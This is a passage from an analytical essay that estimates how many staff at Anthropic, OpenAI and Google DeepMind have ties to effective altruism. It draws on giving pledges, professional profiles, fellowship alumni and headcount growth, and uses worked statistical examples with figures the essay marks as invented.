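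Pollard retells a story that is better evidence of a connection through shared ideas. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalled sharing a car with Amodei when both were doctoral students. They spent the journey discussing "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". Effective altruism defines itself in similar terms. But this was only a conversation between two students, and Kaplan told the story as a joke about how little money they had.

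At least one early gift seems at odds with effective altruism. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that at least one of the founders would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. An effective altruist would normally expect the same money to do far more good in a poorer country. But a founder might have had political reasons for the gift, and one donation is weak evidence of where the other billions will go.

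Anthropic's corporate giving is separate from both the founders' promise and the employees' pledges. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund that the company owns outright. The company's board can add 2% whenever the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic has also promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Canelakes reports that the first recipients included a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. These are popular local causes rather than the kind that effective altruists usually recommend. But the company's executives chose them, and a company may give to local causes to maintain good relations, whatever its staff believe.

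TechCrunch's headline figure of $156 billion for charity combines this fund, the employees' pledges and the match, but excludes the founders' pledge. Of that total, $23 billion (15%) would come from shares that employees themselves had pledged. Using the whole sum to measure staff support for charity, let alone for effective altruism, would overstate that support several times over.

### Giving at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

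If staff at the other labs gave away far fewer shares on the same terms, that would be some evidence that Anthropic attracts a different kind of person. Neither Canelakes nor Faisal compares Anthropic's participation rate with another lab's. The three companies' staff are also in such different positions that comparing raw rates would be misleading.

Google DeepMind is owned by Alphabet, a listed company, so its employees can sell or give away their shares without waiting for their employer to go public. A DeepMind researcher can open a donor-advised fund and transfer Alphabet stock to it without having to tell her employer. Google also matches cash gifts by its staff up to an annual limit, but a count of the employees who use that match would measure something closer to ordinary workplace giving than to a pledge of up to half of one's equity.

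OpenAI's employees could sell their equity earlier than Anthropic's, and by late 2025 they had sold $6.6 billion of shares in a single sale. Anyone who donated from the proceeds did so as a private individual, and outsiders could not link the gift to the company. Company figures might therefore miss an effective altruist at OpenAI who gave away millions, and could count as a participant an Anthropic employee who cares little about charity but ticked a box when she was hired.

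Coverage of the two companies' own giving doesn't fill this gap. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. OpenAI's foundation, like Anthropic's fund, holds a stake in the company, so its size depends on the company's value and not on whether staff give to charity.

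## Work histories and professional profiles

Lab employees who avoid the Forum and the pledge list usually still publish a work history. A researcher could use LinkedIn, personal websites and the acknowledgements of research papers to count the employees who have worked for an EA organisation or received funding from one. Nobody appears to have published a full count like this for any lab.

### How a profile count would work

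A researcher would start with a staff list, or a random sample of a few hundred names from one. LinkedIn users can search by current employer, but people fill in that field themselves, and some forget to change it when they leave. Author lists on papers are more reliable but cover mostly researchers. Directories also go out of date. One public site lists a researcher under Anthropic, although her entry describes her as the founder and chief executive of another company.

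The researcher also has to decide in advance which employers, funders and programmes count as ties to effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours clearly do. A safety nonprofit that gets most of its budget from Coefficient Giving is debatable, and a university department with one Coefficient Giving grant probably shouldn't count. Separate totals for the movement's own organisations and for groups that only receive its money would let readers choose which definition to use.

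Acknowledgements can reveal grants that don't appear on LinkedIn, but they are harder to interpret, because a ten-author paper may list an Open Philanthropy grant that paid only one author.

Two people should then classify the same profiles separately and compare their results. Raw agreement is misleading when ties are rare. If each of them labelled 4% of profiles at random, they would still agree on 92% of the profiles, nearly always because both had answered "no tie". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

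κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the agreement observed and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Two coders who agreed on 97% of profiles would score only about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. They would probably need a tighter definition before going on.

### A recruiter's map of 61 engineers

The closest thing to a published profile count comes from discovr, a recruitment firm with no apparent interest in effective altruism. Its *Anthropic London Research Engineering Talent Map* used LinkedIn data from December 2025 to compare 61 engineers at Anthropic with 94 people the company might hire. Five of the 61 had come from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that has received EA funding. Nine had come from Google, five from Meta, and four each from OpenAI, Amazon and Stripe.

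Five out of 61 is 8%. Even if the 61 were a random sample of Anthropic's research engineers, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 18%. Discovr, which was advertising its services to companies that hire engineers, does not explain how it chose them. It also seems to have counted only where people worked immediately before Anthropic, which would miss anyone who took another job between MATS and Anthropic.

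MATS alumni must be much rarer in the rest of Anthropic than among the engineers discovr looked at, where they made up 8%. Anthropic had roughly 2,500 to 3,400 employees that December, by the same interpolation as for the conference count. If 8% of them had come from MATS, that would be 200 to 280 people, or about half of the 446 fellows MATS had trained by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme. But many of those fellows work at nonprofits, universities, government institutes and other labs.

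### Counting founders

Founders are few and well known, so people have counted them by hand. One wiki lists two of Anthropic's seven founders (29%) as having documented strong ties to effective altruism. The public record supports at least that number, since Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have both signed the 10% Pledge.

A looser definition would also count Daniela Amodei, because she is married to Holden Karnofsky and was once enthusiastic about the movement. That makes three out of seven (43%). If an interest in the ideas is enough, Jared Kaplan would be a fourth (57%), because of a conversation he had about charities as a student.

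Sources also differ on who the founders are. The usual list has seven people, Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Transformer also calls Ben Mann a co-founder, and Mann has called himself an effective altruist. So on the narrowest definition, the known total is none out of seven or one out of eight.

Any of these figures would fairly describe who founded Anthropic, but not who works there now. Counting executives as well would add more people, but it would also raise another dispute, over which jobs are senior enough to include. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for the founders or executives of the other labs.

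Wiki tables of people with EA ties can't replace a count based on staff profiles. Contributors add a name when they come across a connection, but they don't record the hundreds of employees they looked up without finding one or never looked up. The tables therefore can't show what share of staff have EA ties.

### Alumni of training programmes

MATS brings researchers to Berkeley or London for 12 weeks to work with a mentor, often a lab employee. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports 631 participants since late 2021 and says that 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Open Philanthropy has supported the programme repeatedly, including with two grants totalling $2.3 million for research by the winter 2024–25 cohort. A MATS alumnus at a lab therefore has an indirect funding tie to effective altruism, because the money went to MATS, which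 paid the fellow.

MATS names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta among the employers of its alumni but doesn't say how many work at each. If all 631 alumni worked at Anthropic, they would make up 12% of its 5,300 staff, but the real share must be far lower.

The programme's surveys don't show how much lower. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. 1.4% chose "AI capabilities", meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. But alumni on the labs' safety teams generally chose the alignment answer, so the 49% includes both them and people at nonprofits.

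In a later survey, MATS analysed replies from 2025 and gave a "frontier lab" percentage for each cohort, ranging from 50% to 100%. These percentages cannot be used as the rate at which fellows go to labs. Each is based on 4 to 20 people, and MATS warns that its respondents were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. In the most recent cohort, 94% also counted as being at an "AI safety org", so the categories overlap almost completely.

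An EA Forum user examined 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to classify the jobs, and described the results as quick and approximate. He counted about 30 people, or 4.5%, working at frontier labs outside the safety teams. This figure excludes alumni on safety teams, who are probably the larger group because the fellowships train people for safety work. He also found that more than a fifth of the alumni had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up the programmes' advertised totals would count many people more than once.

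Alumni are also probably spread unevenly across a lab. One contributor to a careers discussion on the Forum said that when labs need people to put safety research into products, they mostly choose senior engineers who already work there. Fellows straight out of a training programme rarely have that experience, and they have even less reason to take jobs in sales or finance.

### What a stipend shows about belief

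Taking money that came from an EA funder is weak evidence that someone is an effective altruist. MATS pays its fellows $1,250 a week, feeds and houses them in Berkeley, gives them computing power for experiments and introduces them to people who hire for the labs. An ambitious student with no interest in charity would have good reasons to apply.

In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without any stipend, but this doesn't show whether they came for the cause or for their careers. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes thought these alumni would probably have entered the field anyway. She found that none of the 17 had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected. Without one, it is hard to tell how the programmes affected anyone's career, let alone their beliefs.

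A better argument for treating the stipend as a sign of commitment is that MATS deliberately pays less than a Google internship "to select for value alignment", as Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, explains in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. Someone who turns down the higher salary has given something up. But Kidd also wants the stipend to exceed what doctoral students in computer science earn, because MATS is trying to attract them, so the $1,250 is a raise for a student. Even when a software engineer takes a pay cut to join, that is better evidence of concern about AI than of a tie to effective altruism. Someone on LessWrong gave an account of who enters alignment research, which included the claim that university EA clubs were the main route in. Kidd replied that from MATS's perspective the account seemed "quite wrong".

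Researchers who classify profiles also have to check who funded each fellowship. Anthropic runs and funds its own four-month fellowship, so "AI safety fellow" on a profile may refer to a position with no EA funding.

The number of people with this kind of tie could soon exceed the number of active effective altruists. One estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026 alone, while Moss estimated that there were about 6,500 active effective altruists in 2019. If many of these fellows join labs, a count based on funding will rise even if nobody at the labs changes their mind about how to do good.

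### How false matches swamp a rare trait

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 200, or 4%, have a real tie to effective altruism. A researcher searches all their profiles, finds 80% of those with a tie, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, perhaps because the researcher mistakes a small donation for a job or a co-author's grant for the employee's own. The next table compares the result with the same search on a hypothetical safety team of 100, where 40 people have a tie.

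| | Whole company of 5,000 | Safety team of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a real tie | 200 (4%) | 40 (40%) |
| Real ties found | 160 | 32 |
| People wrongly flagged | 240 | 3 |
| Total reported | 400 (8%) | 35 (35%) |
| Share of the reported names that are wrong | 60% | 9% |

For the company, the search gives twice the true share, and most of the people it identifies have no ties to effective altruism. It works fairly well for the safety team. The error rates are the same in both cases, but the company has 4,800 unconnected people who could be wrongly identified, while the team has only 60. A researcher who tested the search on a safety team and found it accurate enough could then publish a very misleading figure for the company.

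The earlier formula for imperfect searches would give the true figure of 200 if the researcher knew both error rates exactly, but it would give zero if she estimated the rate of false flags at 8%.

Checking by hand is safer. Reading all 400 flagged profiles would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each. If the reader made no mistakes, this would remove the 240 profiles flagged by mistake, and the remaining 160 would give a sound lower bound of 3.2%.

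The 40 people whom the search missed are much harder to find, because they are scattered among 4,600 unflagged profiles. A random check of 100 of those profiles would have about a 42% chance of finding none of them. That result would still be consistent with up to 3% of the unflagged profiles, or about 138, belonging to people with ties. The researcher would have to read around 1,000 unflagged profiles to expect to find nine of the missing people, and she would recognise them only if their profiles mentioned the tie.

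### Estimating the people whom no list contains

Ecologists have a way of estimating how many animals they haven't caught. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake. The same reasoning works with two lists of people:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap.

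In an invented example, a LinkedIn search finds 100 employees who have received a salary or personal grant from an EA organisation. A separate search of paper acknowledgements and funders' published grants finds 60, and 20 people are on both lists. The estimated total is 100 × 60 ÷ 20 = 300. The two searches found 140 different people, so another 160 would be missing from both.

This works only if being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. That is probably not true of lab staff, because discreet people tend to stay off both lists, as they do with the Forum and the pledge.

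Suppose the true total is still 300, made up of 100 open people and 200 discreet ones. LinkedIn reveals 80% of the open group and 10% of the discreet group, again 100 people. The other search finds 50% of the open group and 5% of the discreet group, again 60 people. But now about 41 people are on both lists, 40 of them open. The estimate falls to 100 × 60 ÷ 41, or about 146, less than half the true number. The lists are as long as before, and the researcher could not tell from them that the estimate is wrong.

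False matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. In the first version of the example, adding 20 wrong names to the LinkedIn list would raise it from 300 to 360, since they would rarely be on the second list as well. The estimate can also be too high if the lists cover different kinds of staff. Recruiters and office managers don't write papers, so they would rarely appear in the acknowledgements.

Both lists also have to cover the same kind of connection. A third list would let a researcher test whether people on one list are unusually likely to be on another, but it wouldn't help with employees who stay off all of them.

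### What profiles leave out

Volunteer work is easy to leave out of a professional profile. Kidd's EA Forum profile lists him as an organiser of the University of Queensland's EA group from 2018 to 2021. His MATS biography covers his doctorate, earlier research and advisory posts but not the group. Kidd is open about having run it and probably left it out to keep the biography short, but a researcher who read only the MATS page would record no volunteer tie. Lab employees who ran student EA groups have even less reason to mention them on a profile meant for engineers.

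Some people may have removed EA employers from their profiles after FTX collapsed in 2022. To estimate how often this happens, a researcher could list the people on archived staff pages of EA organisations, find those who now work at labs, and count how many still mention the old job. If 40 former staff had moved to labs and 30 still listed the old job (both invented numbers), a profile search would miss at least a quarter of such people. The method would be more useful for junior staff, whose moves nobody reported, than for people like Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, whose moves from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic are well known.

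Other employees have no public profile, or one that lists only a job title. Suppose 4,000 of a company's 5,000 staff have a usable work history, and 160 of those have a tie to effective altruism. The company-wide share is 4% if the other 1,000 resemble the rest, and 3.2% if none of them has a tie. The lower figure may be closer if most of the 1,000 are support staff, who rarely encounter the movement's career advice. If many are researchers who deleted their profiles to avoid attention, the true share could be above 4%.

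Work histories don't show ties through friends and partners. Daniela Amodei's previous jobs, for example, don't indicate whom she married. A count based on work histories would include someone who spent a year in the accounts department at 80,000 Hours but miss an engineer who shares a house with three people from the organization, even though the engineer may hear more about effective altruism.

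## How the share changed as the labs grew after 2022

Nobody appears to have counted the staff with ties to effective altruism at any lab using the same method on two dates. The belief that their share has fallen since 2022 is therefore mainly an inference from hiring. The labs have hired so many people that the share must have dropped unless new hires had these ties about as often as early staff did. The size of the drop depends on how many of the new hires have ties, and evidence about that is scattered.

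### Headcounts and safety teams

Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees when Kevin Roose visited in July 2023. The Information put the staff at roughly 300 that December and at more than 2,000 in November 2025. By the end of September 2026 the company had about 5,300, according to the registration filing that EconoTimes reported.

Published figures for Anthropic's headcount in early 2026 differ. *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026) reproduces a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson from 5 February, while Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) gave about 1,500 in March. Both numbers look out of date, since the company had already passed 2,000 in November. If headcount grew steadily from November to September, it would have been 2,700 to 3,000 in mid-February. That would mean the people who registered for the EA conference that month were still about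 1% of the staff.

OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023. Intelligibberish put the number at about 4,500 in March 2026 and reported that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The site was wrong about Anthropic, so its figure for OpenAI needs corroboration. Olson gave it a little support by writing in a February column that OpenAI had twice as many employees as Anthropic. Google DeepMind's headcount is harder to determine because it is part of Alphabet.

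Olson (2026) also tried to count the people who work on safety, and wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the figures behind this comparison, about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

| Group | Date | People |
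|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | fewer than 200 |
| Anthropic | December 2023 | about 300 |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | about 940 |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | more than 2,000 |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | about 5,300 |
| OpenAI | November 2023 | about 770 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 | 8,000 (planned) |
| Four labs together | March 2026 | more than 11,000 |
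| Safety staff at the four labs | March 2026 | about 373 |
| Safety staff at OpenAI | Early 2026 | about 200 |
| Safety staff at xAI | Early 2026 | two or three |
| OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | February 2026 | seven, then disbanded |

If the total for the four labs is right, Google DeepMind and xAI together had roughly 3,500 to 4,500 employees in March. That range is what remains after subtracting two uncertain numbers, and it can't show how fast Google DeepMind has grown.

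Olson calls her count "a rough estimate", and Mentat points out that it doesn't define "safety role". A count that included red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), trust and safety work and policy would be much larger than one limited to alignment research. Her figure for the total workforce may also be too low. If she used 2,000 employees for Anthropic when it had closer to 3,000, the four labs had about 12,000 employees and the safety share was 3.1%.

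Subtracting Mentat's figures for OpenAI and xAI leaves about 170 safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, assuming the figures come from the same count. Even if all 170 worked at Anthropic, they would have been about 6% of its staff that March. A company whose safety staff are 4% of the total would need effective altruists in other roles to reach a share of 5%, even if they held every safety post.

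### A model of the falling share

Growth alone can sharply reduce the share of staff with EA connections even as their number rises. For example, a hypothetical company might start with 100 employees, half of whom have some EA connection, and then hire 4,900 more, 3% of whom do. If nobody leaves, the number of connected staff nearly quadruples, from 50 to 197 (50 + 147), but their share falls from 50% to about 4%.

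In general, if a fraction *e* of *E* early staff and a fraction *h* of *H* later hires are connected, then

share = (*eE* + *hH*) / (*E* + *H*).

The next table keeps the early staff as they were and varies *h*.

| Connected among the 4,900 hires | Connected staff in total | Share of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 2.0% |
| 3% | 197 | 3.9% |
| 5% | 295 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 540 | 10.8% |
| 20% | 1,030 | 20.6% |
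| 50% | 2,500 | 50.0% |

The overall share falls in every row except the last, where new hires are as likely to be connected as the first hundred were. That would take 2,500 connected people, or 38% of Moss's estimate of the movement's active members. At a company with this history, the share of staff with the narrower kinds of connection therefore almost certainly fell by a lot, though this is less certain for the broadest kind.

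The share of early staff who were connected hardly affects the result. The 3% row would come to 4.9% if all 100 had been connected and 2.9% if none had. The hiring rate *h* matters far more, and no lab has published a figure like it.

The hiring rate probably changed along the way too. The following version uses Anthropic's real headcounts with invented shares for three waves of hiring.

| Joined | Net new staff | Connected among them (invented) | Share of all staff at the end |
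|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2023 | 300 | 40% | 40% |
| During 2024 | 640 | 10% | 20% |
| January 2025 to September 2026 | 4,360 | 3% | 6% |

More than half of the percentage-point fall happens in 2024, before the company had 1,000 employees. If something like this took place, a description of the staff that was accurate in 2023 was badly out of date by the end of 2024. Journalists were still repeating such descriptions in 2026.

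Turnover would further weaken the early staff's effect on the share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee had been at Anthropic for about nine months by November 2026, which means half the staff had joined since about February. This agrees with the interpolated headcount for February, but it is weak confirmation if Kedrosky used the same growth figures. If 3% of the newer half have an EA connection, the company-wide share would be 6.5% with 10% of the older half connected, and 11.5% with 20%.

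Once few of a company's staff have ties to effective altruism, the share can rise even if few new hires have them. For example, a company where 4% of staff have ties would see its share rise if 5% of the people it hired over a year had them. Anthropic's share could therefore have fallen sharply between 2023 and 2025 and then levelled off or recovered slightly, but comparing only the first and last years would show just a decline.

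OpenAI's hiring had less potential than Anthropic's to dilute the share of staff with ties to effective altruism. OpenAI already had about 770 employees when its board tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, and it grew roughly sixfold over the next two and a half years. Anthropic grew about eighteenfold between December 2023 and September 2026. Nobody has measured the starting share at either company.

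### A different mix of jobs

Anthropic has published more about the make-up of its workforce than other labs have, for reasons unrelated to effective altruism. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied how AI had affected jobs at the company, using employment records, staff surveys, calendars, interviewers' notes and other sources.

Technical teams fell from 61% to 56% of the staff, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The company attributed this partly to the normal growth of business functions in a larger firm and partly to coding tools that let other employees write their own software. Salespeople and lawyers have had less reason than researchers to encounter effective altruism, so the shift should lower the share of staff with ties to it.

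The fall in the proportion of technical staff has only a small effect, though. If 5% of technical staff and 1% of everyone else had ties to effective altruism (invented figures), moving from 61% technical staff to 56% would lower the company's overall share from 3.4% to 3.2%. A large fall has to come from a change in who gets hired within technical or non-technical teams, which can't be measured from job titles.

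The change in seniority may be more informative. Since early 2025, the junior share of technical staff has dropped from 21% to 14%, and the junior share of technical hires from 27% to 9%. Student EA groups and safety fellowships mostly serve people early in their careers, and the median age of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey was 31. Someone with 15 years' experience in 2026 started work at about the time the movement chose its name. Other things being equal, a company that hires more people with that much experience will hire fewer who came up through EA groups.

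However, these figures are shares, and the number of juniors hired may not have fallen. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that Anthropic tripled in size and still hires more technical staff than before. If technical hiring also tripled, 9% of the new total is the same number of juniors as 27% of the old one. Student groups could then supply as many hires as before, but those hires would make up a much smaller share of the workforce. Some fellows also have doctorates or years in industry and might not count as junior.

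A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), traces the change to January 2026, when the teams that used Claude most found they could leave more of the coding and bug-hunting to it. In April the engineering and research teams gave junior hiring a lower priority. About a third of machine-learning managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people. If recruits with ties to effective altruism became rarer as a result, that was a side effect of automation, not evidence of how the company or the recruits felt about the movement.

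Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise. It would be a stretch to read this as favouring one movement, but the study's method is useful here. The researchers ran an automatic classifier over interviewers' scorecards for thousands of people hired since 2024 and counted which abilities the interviewers mentioned. A company that can do this could also check the same people's CVs and calculate what fraction of each quarter's hires had once worked for an EA organisation. That would give the missing *h*, at least for one kind of connection at one lab.

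Hiring has also become less personal. Vendrov recalls that after his interviews at Anthropic in 2022, he had a long, casual chat with a co-founder about how to make AI go well, and decided then to join. Conversations like these favour candidates who already care about the question. From November 2025 to September 2026, Anthropic added more than 300 people a month, net of departures. At that rate, its seven co-founders would each have needed to hold about 45 such conversations a month to speak with just the successful candidates.

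### Who joins the safety and policy teams

Safety teams started with more EA-connected people and have grown less than the companies around them, so the same arithmetic gives a much less certain answer for them. For example, a team might grow from 20 people, 14 of whom have an EA connection, to 100.

| Connected among the 80 hires (invented) | Connected on the team | Share of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 22% |
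| 20% | 30 | 30% |
| 40% | 46 | 46% |
| 60% | 62 | 62% |
| 70% | 70 | 70% |

Here, 70% of recruits must be connected to keep the original share, which is only 56 people. A lab could find that many among a few years of fellowship graduates. The invented company would have needed 2,450 connected recruits to do the same.

Some of the old routes into these teams are still open. Anthropic reports in an advertisement for its safety fellowship that between a quarter and a half of past fellows received full-time offers. Constellation, which runs the Berkeley workspace that hosts the fellows, handles the applications and interviews. Anthropic has therefore kept part of its safety recruiting within the AI safety community.

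If the programme took a hypothetical 100 fellows a year and hired half of them, those 50 people would be under 2% of a year's new staff at Anthropic's recent pace of hiring, but they could make up half of a safety team. Only a few of them might be effective altruists.

The supply of safety specialists has grown more slowly than the labs. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the technical safety workforce grows by about 21% a year, though the figure is rough because it infers the size of some lab teams, such as Google DeepMind's, from their research agendas and output. At that rate, the field would have grown about 1.7-fold between December 2023 and September 2026. For Anthropic to keep drawing the same fraction of its staff from the field over that period, its share of the field would have had to grow tenfold. The company as a whole cannot plausibly have maintained that fraction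 for long, but a safety team that only tripled or quadrupled in size might have.

People from other professions now do part of the work. Red-teaming suits people from computer security, teams that deal with abuse by users need experience from social media companies, and policy teams have reason to hire former officials. Academic machine-learning researchers can move into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with no prior contact with EA. There are no published figures for how many hires came from each background, so it's impossible to say which row of the table is closest to any real team.

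Whether the connected share of a lab's safety team has fallen may depend on which staff the lab counts as part of the team. Suppose an alignment group of 50 has 25 connected members, and the lab merges it with a trust and safety department of 150 that has three. The share falls from 50% to 14% even though nobody has joined or left the lab. Labs reorganise often enough for this to be a practical problem. When OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, it moved the members to other parts of the company and made their former leader chief futurist. A count of safety staff might have lost all seven people, while a count of the whole company would not have changed.

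### Arrivals and departures

The best-known recent arrivals from the movement's institutions are Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, who both had ties to Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that Karnofsky joined in January as a member of technical staff under Jared Kaplan to work on the Responsible Scaling Policy and on safety planning for more advanced systems. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

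Carlsmith followed in mid-November. He had led a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. But one of his first projects there was on corporate campaigns for cage-free eggs, and he recalls being astonished by how much good the early funding might have done. His tie to the movement includes its way of thinking about several causes as well as a shared worry about AI.

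These two hires show that people central to the movement were still willing to join Anthropic after FTX collapsed, and that Anthropic was still willing to hire them. They aren't evidence of how the share changed, because two people are only about 0.05% of the staff added since the end of 2024. It would take around 130 to make up 3% of those hires. Both have more influence than most employees, one over the company's safety rules and the other over Claude's character, so the movement's influence could persist while its share of the staff falls.

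Newspapers have presumably missed other hires. Anthropic did not even announce Karnofsky's appointment, which became public when he updated his LinkedIn profile. A grants analyst making the same move would attract no coverage. Reported hires are therefore a lower bound, and the true number is probably much higher.

Departures have drawn more attention, particularly those from OpenAI. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things people can.) The researcher would have known the team well but had a view about why it was shrinking. Some of those who left belonged to the AI safety community, but that doesn't show how many were effective altruists.

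The share also depends on where connected staff go when they leave. Suppose 15 connected people leave a company of 1,500 that has 60 of them, and all join a rival of 900 that has 90. The first company's share falls from 4% to 3%, and the rival's rises from 10% to 11.5%, but the combined share stays the same. Anthropic began with a departure of this kind, when its seven founders left OpenAI. Departures of connected staff from one lab are therefore weak evidence about the industry as a whole, and may be evidence that the share has risen at another lab.

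Anthropic has lost safety staff as well. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported in February that researchers had publicly resigned from both companies within a week. One was the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, whose departure letter, according to Intelligibberish, described how hard it is to act on one's values under constant pressure to neglect them. But a few resignations barely change the share at a company this size. If five people with ties to effective altruism left a staff of 3,000, the share would drop by less than 0.2 percentage points.

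The effect on recruiting could be larger over a longer period. Nolan writes that the AI safety community was among Anthropic's closest allies for most of its history, and that some prominent members openly broke with it before the listing. Effective altruists who agree with the critics will stop applying, and those who think it better to have careful people inside will continue, but nobody has measured the size of either group.

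### Fewer effective altruists, or fewer people who say so

The number of staff who call themselves effective altruists could fall through new hiring, people leaving the movement, or people no longer using the name. The 2024 EA Survey suggests some reluctance to use the name even among people who still take part in the movement. Tracking staff who joined a lab in the same year would separate these causes.

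Take 100 people who joined a lab in 2022, 40 of whom called themselves effective altruists at the time. By 2026 only 20 of the same 100 do. Hiring can't explain that drop. Among 100 people who joined in 2026, five use the label. If the label lost half its users for reasons that affect everyone, those five correspond to about ten by the standards of 2022. Of the 35-point gap between the old figure of 40% and the new one of 5%, hiring would then account for about 30 points and the label for five. (All these numbers are invented.)

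The calculation assumes that newcomers avoid the effective altruism label as often as earlier staff dropped it, but they may avoid it more. When someone discovered the movement's ideas in 2024, the label was already linked to fraud, and it was later linked to a quarrel with the US government, so that person may never have adopted it. The 2022 group also has to include people who have since left the company. If the most committed members resigned over safety, surveying only those who remained would make it look as if belief had declined.

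The available records differ in how they respond to each kind of change.

| Source | If labs hire fewer connected people | If people only drop the label |
|---|---|---|
| Asking staff whether they are effective altruists | Falls | Falls |
| Past jobs at EA organisations, by year of hiring | Falls | Stays about the same |
| 10% Pledges signed before joining, by year of hiring | Falls | Stays about the same |
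| Conference registrations as a share of staff | Falls | May fall, if people avoid being seen |
| Asking staff about their past involvement in private | Falls | Stays about the same |

Work histories are the most promising public records, because a job at 80,000 Hours in 2019 remains a fact even if the person's views on effective altruism have changed, although some people delete such jobs from their profiles. A researcher could sort a lab's employees by starting year and compare the share of each year's hires who had worked at an effective altruist organization. If the shares held steady from 2021 to 2026 while fewer staff called themselves effective altruists, reticence or a change of heart would be a more likely explanation than a change in hiring. The pledge list would support the same comparison, because each entry has a date.

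Agreement with effective altruism's views on AI has become a poor way to identify people who kept the movement's ideas but stopped using its name. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes how the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, once "a fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists", became a mainstream subject in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew 159 million views. The researcher had not been on a safety team, but had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text.

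An engineer who was very worried about AI in 2018 had quite possibly picked up the worry from effective altruists or rationalists, but in late 2026 she could have picked it up from the news. A count based on shared ideas might therefore show ties to effective altruism rising at every lab in the same months that counts of past jobs, pledges and conference registrations all showed them falling, because it would be measuring how widely the worry had spread.

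Anthropic could measure the share of effective altruists on its staff more easily than any outsider could. Zhou (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that a company study compared 1,334 employees' answers about AI with those of 10,980 American adults. Those employees made up at least a quarter of the staff. If 4% of a representative sample that size called themselves effective altruists, the true share would very probably be between 3% and 5%.

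Two more questions would help distinguish identifying as an effective altruist from having ties to EA organisations: whether the person had ever called themselves an effective altruist, and whether they had ever worked for, taken money from or regularly attended events run by an EA organisation. Grouping the answers by the year each person joined their lab would show how much of any fall in the share came from hiring.
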